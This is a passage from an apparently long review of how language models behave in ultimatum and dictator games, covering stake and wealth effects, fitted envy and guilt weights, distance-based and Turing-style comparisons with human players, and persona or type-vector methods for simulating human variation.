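Polachek and colleagues fitted a line on which the villagers' offers fell by about 4.6 points with each tenfold increase in the pie. A fitted line is a poor summary of Opus 4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose offers did not fall steadily as the villagers' did. Under the first version of the prompt, Opus 4.1 had almost the same slope as the villagers, 4.4 points, but its offers went from 23 per cent up to 37, down to 8 and back up to 13. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a slope of zero because its offers rose steeply and then fell again.

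Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers, as a share of the pie, fell at every step, and Polachek and colleagues suggest that it can take the value of the stakes into account. The decline could also come from making very small offers in whole rupees. One rupee is 5 per cent of a 20-rupee pie, 0.5 per cent of a 200-rupee pie and 0.05 per cent of a 2,000-rupee pie, so a proposer that always offered one rupee would show the same pattern while ignoring the stakes. Gemini's offers were not always one rupee, but they averaged only about 1 rupee from the smallest pie, under 3 from the next and about 6 from the one after that.

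GPT-5.1 arguably resembles the villagers more closely in this respect. Its offers fell from 50 to 42 per cent over the three increases in stakes that the villagers also faced, dropping each time, and rose only at 200,000 rupees, a stake no villager played for. The last of the three drops was too small to be statistically significant, but so was the change in the villagers' offers at their last increase, which is based on 24 proposers.

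A model that matched the villagers perfectly would not necessarily respond to stakes as people in general do. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found almost no effect in the ultimatum game, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between offers at high and low stakes. In the dictator game, larger stakes reduced gifts slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations. The Czech students' offers did fall over a range of stakes as wide as the models', but the stakes explained only about 3 per cent of the variation between offers. Language models do not all respond to larger stakes in the same direction either, as Araujo and Uhlig had already found with six models.

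### A few hundred rupees of wealth

Some of the villagers had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, and others had no chance to earn any. Having earned money made no significant difference to their offers. Polachek and colleagues put the same contrast into one sentence of the prompt, and nine of the ten models offered less when told they had the 493 rupees. Offers fell by about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 for the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 1 point more.

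The wealth contrast differs somewhat from the one the villagers faced. A villager who had earned nothing in the experiment still had a home and an income, whereas a model told it has "0 Rupees in wealth" is playing someone penniless. Such a person might well make a safe offer because a refusal would leave them with nothing. If that were the reason, the effect should disappear in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Polachek and colleagues report the wealth effect only for the ultimatum game, but their data are public and could be used to check the dictator game.

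Sonnet 4.5's replies are hard to reconcile with any such reasoning. At 200,000 rupees, its published averages are consistent with an offer of 40 per cent in every reply without wealth and 30 per cent in every reply with it, although the two conditions differed by only 493 rupees, a quarter of one per cent of the pie. At 20,000 rupees, where the same money should matter more, Sonnet offered 30 per cent in both conditions.

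### Asking a second time for a human answer

The second version of the ultimatum prompt adds the sentence "Respond as if you are human" just before the instruction to reply with a number. Every prompt already opened with almost the same words, so the addition only repeats the request in a more prominent place.

The repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offer by 30 points, Opus 4.1's by 21, GPT-4's by 15 and DeepSeek-R1's by 8. Offers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 5 points or less, and GPT-5.1's did not change. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 3 points less and Sonnet 4.5 offered 7 points less. Sonnet gave the same answer, 30 per cent, in all 1,500 replies.

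Polachek and colleagues read this as sensitivity to wording rather than knowledge of how people behave, because most of the models whose offers rose had already offered more than the villagers. That is true of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, on average, GPT-4, but Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had offered far less. The added sentence brought the offers of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro closer to the villagers', to about 11 and 5 per cent of a 2,000-rupee pie on the fitted lines. It raised Kimi's offers to about 35 per cent, more than twice the villagers' average.

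Seven of the ten models ended up between 30 and 46 per cent, the range that studies report for people who play without the advice. This fits DeepSeek-R1's printed reasoning, in which "human" means the 30 to 40 per cent it attributes to studies. Asking for human behaviour seems to produce that general figure, even when the prompt describes a particular experiment in which people given the same advice offered about half as much.

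## Envy and guilt: fitting a fairness formula to model choices

A model can look fair on one measure, such as offers, gifts or acceptance thresholds, and selfish on another. Economists often summarise all three with two weights, one for envy and one for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt introduced these weights in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain why people often share when they bargain in pairs but act selfishly in competitive markets. Since 2024, several research groups have estimated the same weights for language models.

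### The formula

Let x be a player's own money and y the other player's. The player's utility, the quantity the player tries to make as large as possible, is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The first penalty subtracts alpha (α) for each point the player is behind, and the second subtracts beta (β) for each point the player is ahead. Economists call α envy and β guilt. Suppose the pie is split 70 to 30, a gap of 40 points. A player with 30 points and an α of 0.5 loses 20 to envy and values the outcome at 10. A player with 70 points and a β of 0.25 loses 10 to guilt and values it at 60. A player with both weights at zero is purely self-interested.

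Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also kept β below 1, because at 1 a player would throw away a dollar to shrink their lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. At an α of 4, a player will give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from someone who has more.

### From a threshold to an envy weight

Take a pie of size 1 and an offer s below half. If the responder accepts, she has s and the proposer has 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing is worth zero. She is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

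α = s / (1 − 2s).

A responder whose threshold is 20 per cent of the pie therefore has an α of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A threshold of 30 per cent gives 0.75. A threshold of 46.7 per cent, the average minimum for Mistral 7B in Araujo and Uhlig's study, gives about 7.

The jump from 0.75 to 7 comes from the denominator, which shrinks to zero as s approaches one half. Raising a threshold of 20 per cent by one point moves α only from 0.33 to 0.36. Raising Mistral's threshold by one point moves α from about 7 to more than 10, and lowering it by one point moves α to 5.3. At 49 per cent, α is 24.5. A difference in thresholds small enough to be noise can therefore look like a large difference in envy. Averaging α across replies also gives a different result from averaging the thresholds first. If a model names 30 per cent in half its replies and 45 per cent in the other half, the average α is 2.6, but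 the α of the average threshold is only 1.5. It is safer to compare the thresholds themselves.

No value of the envy parameter α fits a responder who refuses an even split, because both players would get the same amount. The formula therefore can't fit the models in Bin Tareaf's test that refused essentially every offer up to half the pie.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights that fits human play in earlier ultimatum experiments. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. The corresponding thresholds are 0, 25, 33 and 44 per cent. For guilt, they assumed that 30 per cent of people have a β of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25 and 40 per cent have 0.6.

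A later benchmark, Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. The envy figure matches Mistral's threshold only by coincidence, since it corresponds to a threshold of about 24 per cent. Envy was larger than guilt in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, so the assumption that being behind is worse than being ahead is doubtful even for people.

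### The dictator who gives 30 per cent

A dictator who gives away a share s, up to half, is ahead by 1 − 2s. The dictator's utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

This is a straight line in s. If β is above 0.5, the line rises and the dictator gives half. If β is below 0.5, it falls and the dictator gives nothing. A dictator who gives 30 per cent must have a β of exactly 0.5, but at that value every gift from nothing to half is equally good, so the formula cannot explain the choice of 30 per cent.

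Fehr and Schmidt cite the 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, in which about 60 per cent of dictators gave more than nothing and less than half. They concede that the straight-line formula fails for these gifts, and suggest letting guilt grow faster than the dictator's lead. For example, if the penalty is b(1 − 2s)², the best gift is 1/2 − 1/(8b), and a dictator with b = 0.625 gives exactly 30 per cent.

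The simple formula can explain an average gift of 30 per cent from a group, since six people in ten could be giving half and the rest nothing. It can't fit a model that gives 30 per cent in every reply, and it can fit one that switches between half and nothing only if β changes from reply to reply. A model that always gives half is easier to fit, but its gifts show only that β is above 0.5.

### Six models from 2023 and 2024

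Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models on the ultimatum game with pies of up to 10 dollars. They fitted the formula only to models that correctly worked out both players' payoffs in more than 80 per cent of their replies. Six passed, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B. They sampled each game setting 100 times at a temperature of 1. The paper gives the number of settings as 56 where it reports the fitted weights, but as 10 where it reports offers and acceptance rates. The correct number for the ultimatum game is probably 10, since the paper's separate gambling game also had 56.

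Ross and colleagues found more guilt and less envy in the models than in people, and concluded that models are generally more willing than people to accept low offers. Llama 2 13B was an exception. It refused every offer, and its envy weight was too large to fit on their chart.

The guilt result depends on a doubtful way of estimating β. Ross and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus the share of the pie that the model offered. They credit this method to *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011), which used it for a different game. In that game, a dictator chose between keeping 20 pounds, with nothing for the other player, and an equal split that gave each player x pounds. A dictator who is indifferent between the two has 20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20. One who would accept a small x for the sake of equality therefore has a high β, meaning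 strong guilt.

A large offer in the ultimatum game is generous, but Ross and colleagues' method assigns more guilt to smaller offers. A proposer who offers nothing gets a β of 1, the most guilt the formula allows. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered the most, 62 per cent, and has the lowest β, 0.38, while GPT-4 offered the least, 46 per cent, and has the highest, 0.54. The average human proposer, who offers 40 per cent, would get 0.60 by the same method, more than any of the six models. The models seem guiltier than people only because the human figure they were compared with came from another method.

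Reversing the sign would not fix this, because offers also depend on the fear of refusal. With the human responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a proposer with no guilt does best by offering a third of the pie. Unless envy is negative, meaning that the player enjoys being behind, the formula never predicts an offer above half, so it cannot account for GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62 per cent.

### Gemma-7B as Joseph and Kelly

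Corazzini and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-7B in November 2025. They used pies of 2 to 10 units and whole-unit offers, ran each set-up 100 times at a temperature of 1, and calculated α from the acceptance threshold. The fit gave an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542. They put typical human values at 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. They concluded that Gemma's choices show less aversion to being behind than people's do and more aversion to being ahead, which makes the second aversion the stronger one, whereas in people the first is usually stronger.

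The α of 0.454 is hard to reconcile with Gemma's choices. A responder with that α would refuse 2 units out of 10, but Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. The likely cause is that offers were made in whole units. A responder with no envy accepts 1 unit, and if that is treated as the point of indifference, the formula gives an α of 1 for a pie of 3, 0.5 for a pie of 4 and 0.125 for a pie of 10. For a pie of 2 it divides by zero. The average over pies of 3 to 10 is 0.34, even though this responder accepts every positive offer. The true point of indifference could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 unit, and smaller steps or larger pies would narrow it down.

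The β seems to have the same fault as in the 2024 study. It equals 1 minus an offer of 45.8 per cent, and Gemma's average offers in the gender comparisons were between 46 and 48 per cent. If Corazzini and colleagues calculated it this way, their reading of the gender results also needs reversing. They found slightly higher guilt in female proposers and took this to mean more concern for others, but a higher β would mean female proposers offered slightly less.

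The other gender differences were small. Offers to male responders had a spread of about 6 per cent of the pie, against 8 per cent for female responders. On a pie of 10, the thresholds for Joseph (1.52 units) and Kelly (1.46) give α values of 0.22 and 0.21. On a pie of 4, the same thresholds give 1.58 and 1.35. On a pie of 3, Kelly's α is 18, and Joseph's is minus 38 because his threshold is just over half the pie. A claim about gender and envy would therefore depend almost entirely on which pie sizes were included in the average.

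### GPT-4o in three games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, avoided some of these problems. They had GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs and 50 repetitions, and estimated the one set of weights that made all its choices most probable. They also asked the model what it expected the other player to do, so that the fit could separate guilt from fear of refusal. Their formula has a third weight, for acting as one would want everyone to act, which came out small. The human weights come from 112 people who played the same games.

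The table lists the fitted weights next to the human ones. The last column gives the threshold each α implies in an ordinary ultimatum game.

| Player | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical values in Corazzini and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 27 to 33% |
| People, average in Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.47 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Gemma-7B, Corazzini and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.54 | 24% |
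| People, in the games of Lu and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.24 | 12% |
| GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.61 | 3% |

The human rows differ from each other by more than some models differ from people. Gemma's fitted envy is lower than in the first human row and about the same as in the second.

GPT-4o's high guilt weight fits its choices as a proposer. Given a choice between an equal and an unequal split, it offered the equal one 96 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for people. Its low envy weight is less convincing, because as a responder it was no more tolerant of unequal splits than people were. Averaged over the six sets of payoffs, GPT-4o accepted the unequal split 92 per cent of the time and people 91 per cent. At the most unequal split, 85 to 15, where a refusal left both players with 10, GPT-4o accepted in 54 per cent of cases and people in 81 per cent. The low weight probably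 comes from the other two games, in which GPT-4o nearly always cooperated when moving first, although the other player could take advantage and end up with more.

Lu and colleagues say the weights summarise GPT-4o's behaviour and do not recover its real preferences. GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, so it may have been following a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible". Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated but accepted unequal offers, as a player with both weights at zero would.

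### One pair of weights for several games

The formula's main advantage is that it puts offers, gifts and refusals on one scale, so that choices in one game predict choices in another. This works only if the weights stay the same from game to game, and results for several models suggest they don't.

Under the formula, a dictator who gives half has a β above 0.5, and a proposer with such a β also offers half, whatever she expects the responder to do. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave 49 per cent as a dictator but offered 23 per cent as a proposer, and no single β produces both. The same is true of any model that clearly offers less than it gives, as half of their ten models did on average. The formula also predicts that multiplying the pie by ten will not change any threshold or offer as a share of the pie, but most of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested changed the share they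 offered.

The formula fits one model's choices but not another's in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, where a refusal pays the responder 40 points. If the proposer still gets nothing, refusing puts the responder 40 points ahead and is worth 40 − 40β. With no envy and a β of 0.2, that is 32, which fits Qwen3-32B's boundary between 30 and 33 as well as a mild concern for the proposer does. Qwen2.5-14B refused 33 in the ordinary game, which requires an α of at least 0.97. With that much envy, accepting 25 is worth about −24. But the model accepted 25 when refusing paid 40, which would require a β of about 1.6, far above the limit of 1.

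People are not very consistent across games either. When Blanco and colleagues had 61 people play four games, the envy and guilt weights predicted the group's choices fairly well, but one person's weights from the ultimatum and dictator games did little to predict that person's choices in the other two. A mismatch between games therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, but it does mean that a weight measured in one game poorly predicts what a model will do in another.

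Changing the description of a game can also shift the weights. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in dictator-style games and were more averse to inequality than people usually are. When the prompt hid the social side of the situation, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model's weights are stable. They estimated the weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and allowed for short-sighted planning and random slips so that mistakes would not count as preferences. Weights from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict how the models played in three group dilemmas about shared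 resources and contributions. Weights estimated in one dilemma had some predictive value in the other two. This suggests that weights carry over better between similar games than from a simple choice task to a game with other players, so weights meant to predict bargaining should be estimated from bargaining games.

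## Whether models reproduce the spread of human choices

Qwen2.5-14B offered 40 every time in the ultimatum game, but it passed Bin Tareaf's equivalence test because the test compares only average offers. People's offers vary, and a model used to simulate a group of people has to reproduce that variation as well.

### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose 60 per cent of proposers offer 50 and the other 40 per cent offer 25. Their average offer is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. A model that always offers 40 has the same average, but none of these proposers offers 40.

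The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two sets of choices are. Picture each set as piles of earth along a line from 0 to 100. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one set of piles into the other, counting the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. The model has a single pile at 40. To turn it into the human pattern, we move 60 per cent of it up by 10 points and 40 per cent down by 15, so the distance is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. The general formula is

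W = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx,

where U(x) and V(x) are the shares of the two groups that chose x or less. In the example these shares differ by 0.4 between 25 and 40 and by 0.6 between 40 and 50, which again gives 12. Researchers often divide the result by the range of possible choices, so 12 points out of 100 becomes 0.12.

A model that always offers 50 is only 10 points away from these people, although its average is 10 points too high. A model that always gives the same answer gets the smallest distance by giving the human median, which may not be near the mean. A distance of zero is an unrealistic target because two samples of people also differ from each other. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests built from behavioural experiments, estimates the lowest distance to expect by drawing 1,000 new samples from the human answers and measuring their distance from the original answers.

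The difference matters for anyone who uses simulated responders to choose an offer. On MobLab, a platform where teachers run economic games with their classes, 5,291 responders named the lowest share of 100 dollars they would accept. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* reports a mean of 34.9 and a median of 40. If every simulated responder had a minimum of 34.9, an offer of 35 would always succeed and the proposer would keep 65. At least half of the real players wanted 40 or more, so a proposer who offered them 35 would earn at most 32.5 on average.

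### A test that a model can pass with one answer

MobLab data became a common benchmark for language models in 2024, when Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Walter Yuan and Matthew Jackson published *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 players in games including the ultimatum and dictator games. According to Teo's summary, the models showed more concern for the other player than people did, but on average were "statistically indistinguishable from a random human".

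Their test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and the more typical human answer wins. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, write the model's win rate as

Pr(p_a > p_h),

where p_a is the share of people who chose the model's answer and p_h is the share who chose the same answer as the person drawn.

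In the invented example, the model that always offers 40 never wins, because nobody else offers 40. The model that always offers 50 beats everyone who offered 25 and ties with everyone who offered 50, so it wins 40 per cent of the time and never loses. A randomly chosen person, compared with another, wins 24 per cent of the time and loses just as often, so on this test the model that always gives the most common answer scores as more human than an actual person.

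This happens with real models too. Saxena and colleagues tested eight language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on seven roles from the games that Mei and colleagues used. Several had higher win rates than people. The study also tested ten decision models, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The four strongest decision models had lower win rates than every language model, but they were closer to people on the Wasserstein distance in 79 of 80 comparisons.

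This doesn't show which kind of model behaves more like people. In some of these games, people's choices are spread almost evenly over the range, so a model that picked at random would also match them fairly closely. A good simulation has to do well on both measures.

### Four models against the classroom players

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used the human data from the 2024 study to test four newer models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model gave 100 valid answers in each of five roles. The roles were dictator, proposer, responder (who named the lowest amount it would accept), contributor to a shared pot in a public goods game, and player in a game of risk.

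The table compares the models with people. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's answers as a percentage of the possible range, averaged over the five roles.

| Player | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Minimum as responder | Spread | Roles in which it failed the Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | higher | no clear difference | lower | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | higher | no clear difference | no clear difference | 3 | 1 |
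| Qwen2.5-7B | higher | higher | lower | 11 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no clear difference | no clear difference | lower | 22 | 2 |
| People | | | | 23 | |

GPT-4o gave 50 dollars in every run as dictator, and as responder it was willing to accept 1 dollar in all 100 runs. These answers fit the weights Lu and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o in other games, which showed strong guilt and almost no envy. A responder who will accept as little as 1 per cent has an envy weight of about 0.01.

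GPT-4o was nevertheless the only model that passed the Turing test in every role. It could pass as responder only if 1 dollar is one of the more common human answers, which is plausible in classes that are studying the game. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can behave like people, but for the responder role it would be more accurate to say that GPT-4o behaves like one kind of student.

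Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's, but it failed the test more often than any other model, so its answers must have been spread over the wrong amounts. The amount of variation also depends on settings unrelated to human behavior, such as temperature. Wang and colleagues ran each model at its default temperature, which is 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek. When the models had to choose from 21 listed options instead of naming any number, their average answers also changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons.

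### Variation between runs and variation between people

Repeated runs of one model are not a sample of different people, even when the answers vary as much as Llama's. Most models vary much less than that. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models on cognitive tasks, sampled models repeatedly at a temperature of 1. It found 72 per cent of the human variation in GPT-5.2's answers, 38 per cent in Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 14 per cent in Gemma 4's and 10 per cent in Claude Opus's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of survey respondents and asked it the same questions repeatedly. The variation between runs was 12 per cent of the variation among real people that the descriptions left unexplained.

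Raising the temperature does little to vary a model's answers when the model puts nearly all its probability on one of them. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports an experiment on how people and a model interpret words such as "only", in which the model's answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2.

The problem shows up in dictator games with two options, where the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the shares of people and of model responses choosing a given option. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses six such games, and people were fairly evenly divided in five of them. With no special prompt, the model's share differed from the human share by 42 percentage points on average. A model that always chose the same option would differ from an even division by 50 points.

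Models often describe the spread of choices more accurately than they reproduce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer is a 70 to 30 split between two options. The model gave exactly those shares when asked to describe the distribution, but it chose the same option in all 200 calls when asked to draw one outcome at a time.

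A researcher can ask a model to estimate the whole distribution of human choices. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) did this in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, using the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries. They asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people facing the same decision and to estimate how many would make each choice.

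GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the proportions wrong. In the 41 standard experiments with full data, 35 per cent of people gave nothing, 26 per cent gave half and 9 per cent gave everything. GPT-4 predicted 22, 16 and 22 per cent. Across all 94 standard experiments, it predicted an average gift of 42.4 per cent of the pie, while the actual average was 30.6 per cent. Capraro and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made GPT-4 too optimistic about people, though they had no way to test this.

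### One person's traits for each agent

If a model gives nearly the same answer each time, a researcher can vary the prompt by giving each simulated player a different character. The characters together should match a real population, which is not the aim of a persona prompt that makes a model greedy or fair.

*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* gave 1,000 agents characters based on a survey of 1,000 people in the United States, who answered questions for real money. Each agent received one person's scores on 21 tendencies, including altruism, trust, patience, and dislike of having less than someone else, along with that person's age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test. A second version used only six of the 21 tendencies, and a third used no character at all. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The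 temperature was zero, so nearly all the variation between proposers had to come from the characters.

The agents split 100 coins in the ultimatum game, and the human data for comparison came from classroom games on MobLab. Without characters, the models accepted almost any offer above 20. When given characters, they refused low offers more often, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the offer, as it does among people.

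The characters helped less with proposers. Gemini offered 40 almost every time without them, and its offers clustered tightly around 50 with them, even though each agent had a different description. Claude's offers did spread out, mostly below 50. The researchers think that a proposer has to guess how the responder will react, and that a list of traits doesn't help much with this. The list may also make the responder's task unusually easy, since saying that someone dislikes having less nearly describes how they respond to a low offer.

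The published Wasserstein distances fell for all three models in both roles. For GPT-4o with all 21 traits, they fell by about 70 per cent for responders and 18 per cent for proposers. But the proposer figures can't be distances between offers. Gemini offered 40 almost every time, and its distance is about 0.015, or 1.5 coins if that is a share of the pie. Proposers on MobLab offered 44 on average, so their distance from a model that always offers 40 must be at least 4 coins. The distance would be about 0.015 if the researchers had compared the heights of the bars in the two charts and ignored which offers the bars stood for. A model that always offered 90 would then get the same score as one that always offered 40. The acceptance curves are better evidence of an improvement than these distances.

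The researchers acknowledge another limit of the design. The people who supplied the traits did not play the game, so nobody can check whether an agent with one person's traits plays as that person would. Any collection of characters that varied by about the right amount could produce a good match.

### Fitting a population with type vectors

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), by Benjamin Manning and the four researchers from the 2024 Turing test, uses much shorter character descriptions. Each is a type vector, a list of scores from 1 to 5 on up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. For example, a player might have altruism 2 and risk aversion 4. Using all five traits gives 3,125 possible types. For each type, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for ten choices in each of ten roles, including dictator, proposer and responder.

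The human data come from MobLab and cover 119,147 choices by 78,657 people in more than 35 countries. Most were students playing in class, and many played for no money. Dictators gave 25.7 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Proposers offered 44.1 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

For each game, the researchers set the proportion of each type in the simulated population to minimize the Wasserstein distance to the human choices. With no type in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mostly gave one or two answers per game. Adding a single trait brought its choices much closer to the human ones, and risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust together reproduced most of the spread across the ten roles. Adding altruism and fairness helped little, except for proposers. When the researchers chose the best traits for each game separately, two traits were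 often enough to match the human choices as closely as a random sample of 1,000 people would.

Teo argues that no amount of prompting can remove the difference between models and people. These fits are evidence against that claim for the distribution of choices in a single game, but the researchers needed the human answers to find the proportions of each type. For example, one type that offers 25 and another that offers 50 would fit the invented population perfectly once their weights were set to 40 and 60 per cent. A close fit therefore shows that the prompts can produce every common human choice, but not that the model can predict how common each choice is.

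A trait can help even if it has nothing to do with the games. The researchers tried unrelated traits, such as the amount of milk a person takes in coffee, and a single one matched individual players better than no trait because changing its level made GPT-4.1's choices vary. Adding more unrelated traits soon stopped helping, and with two or more traits, the economic ones fitted best. The economic traits also had similar effects in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the method does not depend on one model.

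Matching one person in several games is harder, because a single type has to fit all of that person's choices. The researchers tried this with 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. With no type, the model's choices differed from a typical person's by 29 per cent of the possible range. The best single trait reduced this difference to 13 per cent, and adding more than three traits reduced it little further. For 448 people, about a quarter of the group, no type brought the difference within 10 per cent.

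### Predicting a person in a game left out of the fit

To test whether a type carries over to a new game, the researchers left out one game at a time. They chose the type that best fitted a person's choices in the other games, asked GPT-4.1 to play the left-out game as that type, and compared its choice with the person's. The benchmark was a machine-learning model that also used the person's choices in the other games, but had been trained on other people's choices in the left-out game.

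The table gives the approximate average error, in points out of 100, for the three roles that matter here.

| Way of predicting one person's choice | Dictator's gift | Proposer's offer | Responder's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 36 | 28 | 30 |
| The choice of another person at random | 25 | 19 | 21 |
| The person's type, with the best number of traits | 20 | 14 | 15 |
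| Machine learning on the same game | 19 | 11 | 12 |

Across all ten roles, the error from the types was 1.11 times that of the machine-learning model. This makes the types look better than they are, because the researchers picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the results. With the same number for every game, the ratio is between 1.24 and 1.35, though the researchers still used those results to choose the particular traits. Strategic sophistication, the best single trait over all games, gave a larger error for responders than copying another person at random.

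Copying a random person is also an easy method to beat. In the invented population, a random other person's offer is off by 12 points on average, while always guessing the median of 50 is off by 10. Whatever the distribution, always guessing the median never does worse on average than copying a random person. A type that predicts better than a random person may therefore reflect only what most people do in the game. Comparing it with a constant guess at the human median would show how much it adds about the individual.

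Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, used separate data for fitting and testing. They built player profiles from records of earlier experiments, chose which features to include, and then simulated new participants playing under new rules. They did this for public goods games, three-person bargaining, and a game in which players request amounts of money.

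Within each kind of game, a profile with one well-chosen feature predicted the new outcomes better than no profile or a general-purpose persona. Profiles with every feature did no better than profiles with one. When Na and colleagues used profiles from one kind of game to simulate another, the gains were uneven, and sometimes the predictions were worse than with no profile. This suggests that using a profile built from public goods games to simulate bargaining would be risky.

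### Training on one person's choices in several tasks

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, trained a model, rather than just prompting it, to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. They recruited participants online in the United States, and each completed six of twelve tasks. The public data contain 261,551 decisions by 591 people. The tasks include gambling, learning to classify figures, a public goods game and an ultimatum game in which each person both made an offer and named the minimum they would accept.

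Asano and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Psych-101 to make their version of Centaur, an earlier model of human choice. Psych-101 is a large collection of psychology experiments, but it does not link one person's choices across tasks. The researchers then trained the model further on the linked data to make Cross-Centaur. The prompt describes one task, what the person did in it, and the next task. The model predicts what the person did in the next task.

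The measure is the negative log likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower scores are better. Unlike the Turing test, this measure heavily penalises a model that gives only the most common answer. In the invented population, a model that gives 60 per cent to an offer of 50 and 40 per cent to an offer of 25 scores 0.67. A model that gives 99 per cent to 50 and 1 per cent to 25 scores 1.85, because four people in ten made the offer to which it gave only 1 per cent.

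The table shows the ultimatum game scores. The first column covers people whose choices were not in the training data. For the second, the researchers also removed the ultimatum game from the linked data, so Cross-Centaur had not seen it at that stage of training.

| Model | New people | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with no training on human choices | 5.03 | 3.76 |
| Centaur | 1.58 | 1.83 |
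| Cross-Centaur | 1.55 | 1.78 |

Most of the improvement came from the general training on human choices that had already produced Centaur, and the linked data added little. Cross-Centaur assigned the actual answers about 3 per cent more probability than Centaur did for new people, and about 5 per cent more for the new game. On the third social task, in which people chose how to divide money between themselves and a stranger, it did slightly worse than Centaur in both tests.

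To test whether the model used information about the person, Asano and colleagues replaced the record in the prompt with another person's. For the social tasks, using the right person's record from another social task instead of someone else's improved the score from 1.130 to 1.094. Using the right person's record from a different kind of task, such as gambling, improved it only from 1.125 to 1.120. For this model, a person's choices in one social game seem to help slightly in predicting their choices in another, while their gambling choices seem to help very little.

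In a gambling task, Cross-Centaur's predictions of how much each person would lose through poor choices varied less than the actual losses, even though the model was trained on individuals. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.84, so the predictions distinguished people who did well from those who did badly. The predictions may have varied less because extra training pushes a model towards typical behaviour. It is not yet known whether its predicted ultimatum offers also cover too narrow a range, but others can test this because the 591 people's offers and minimums are public.

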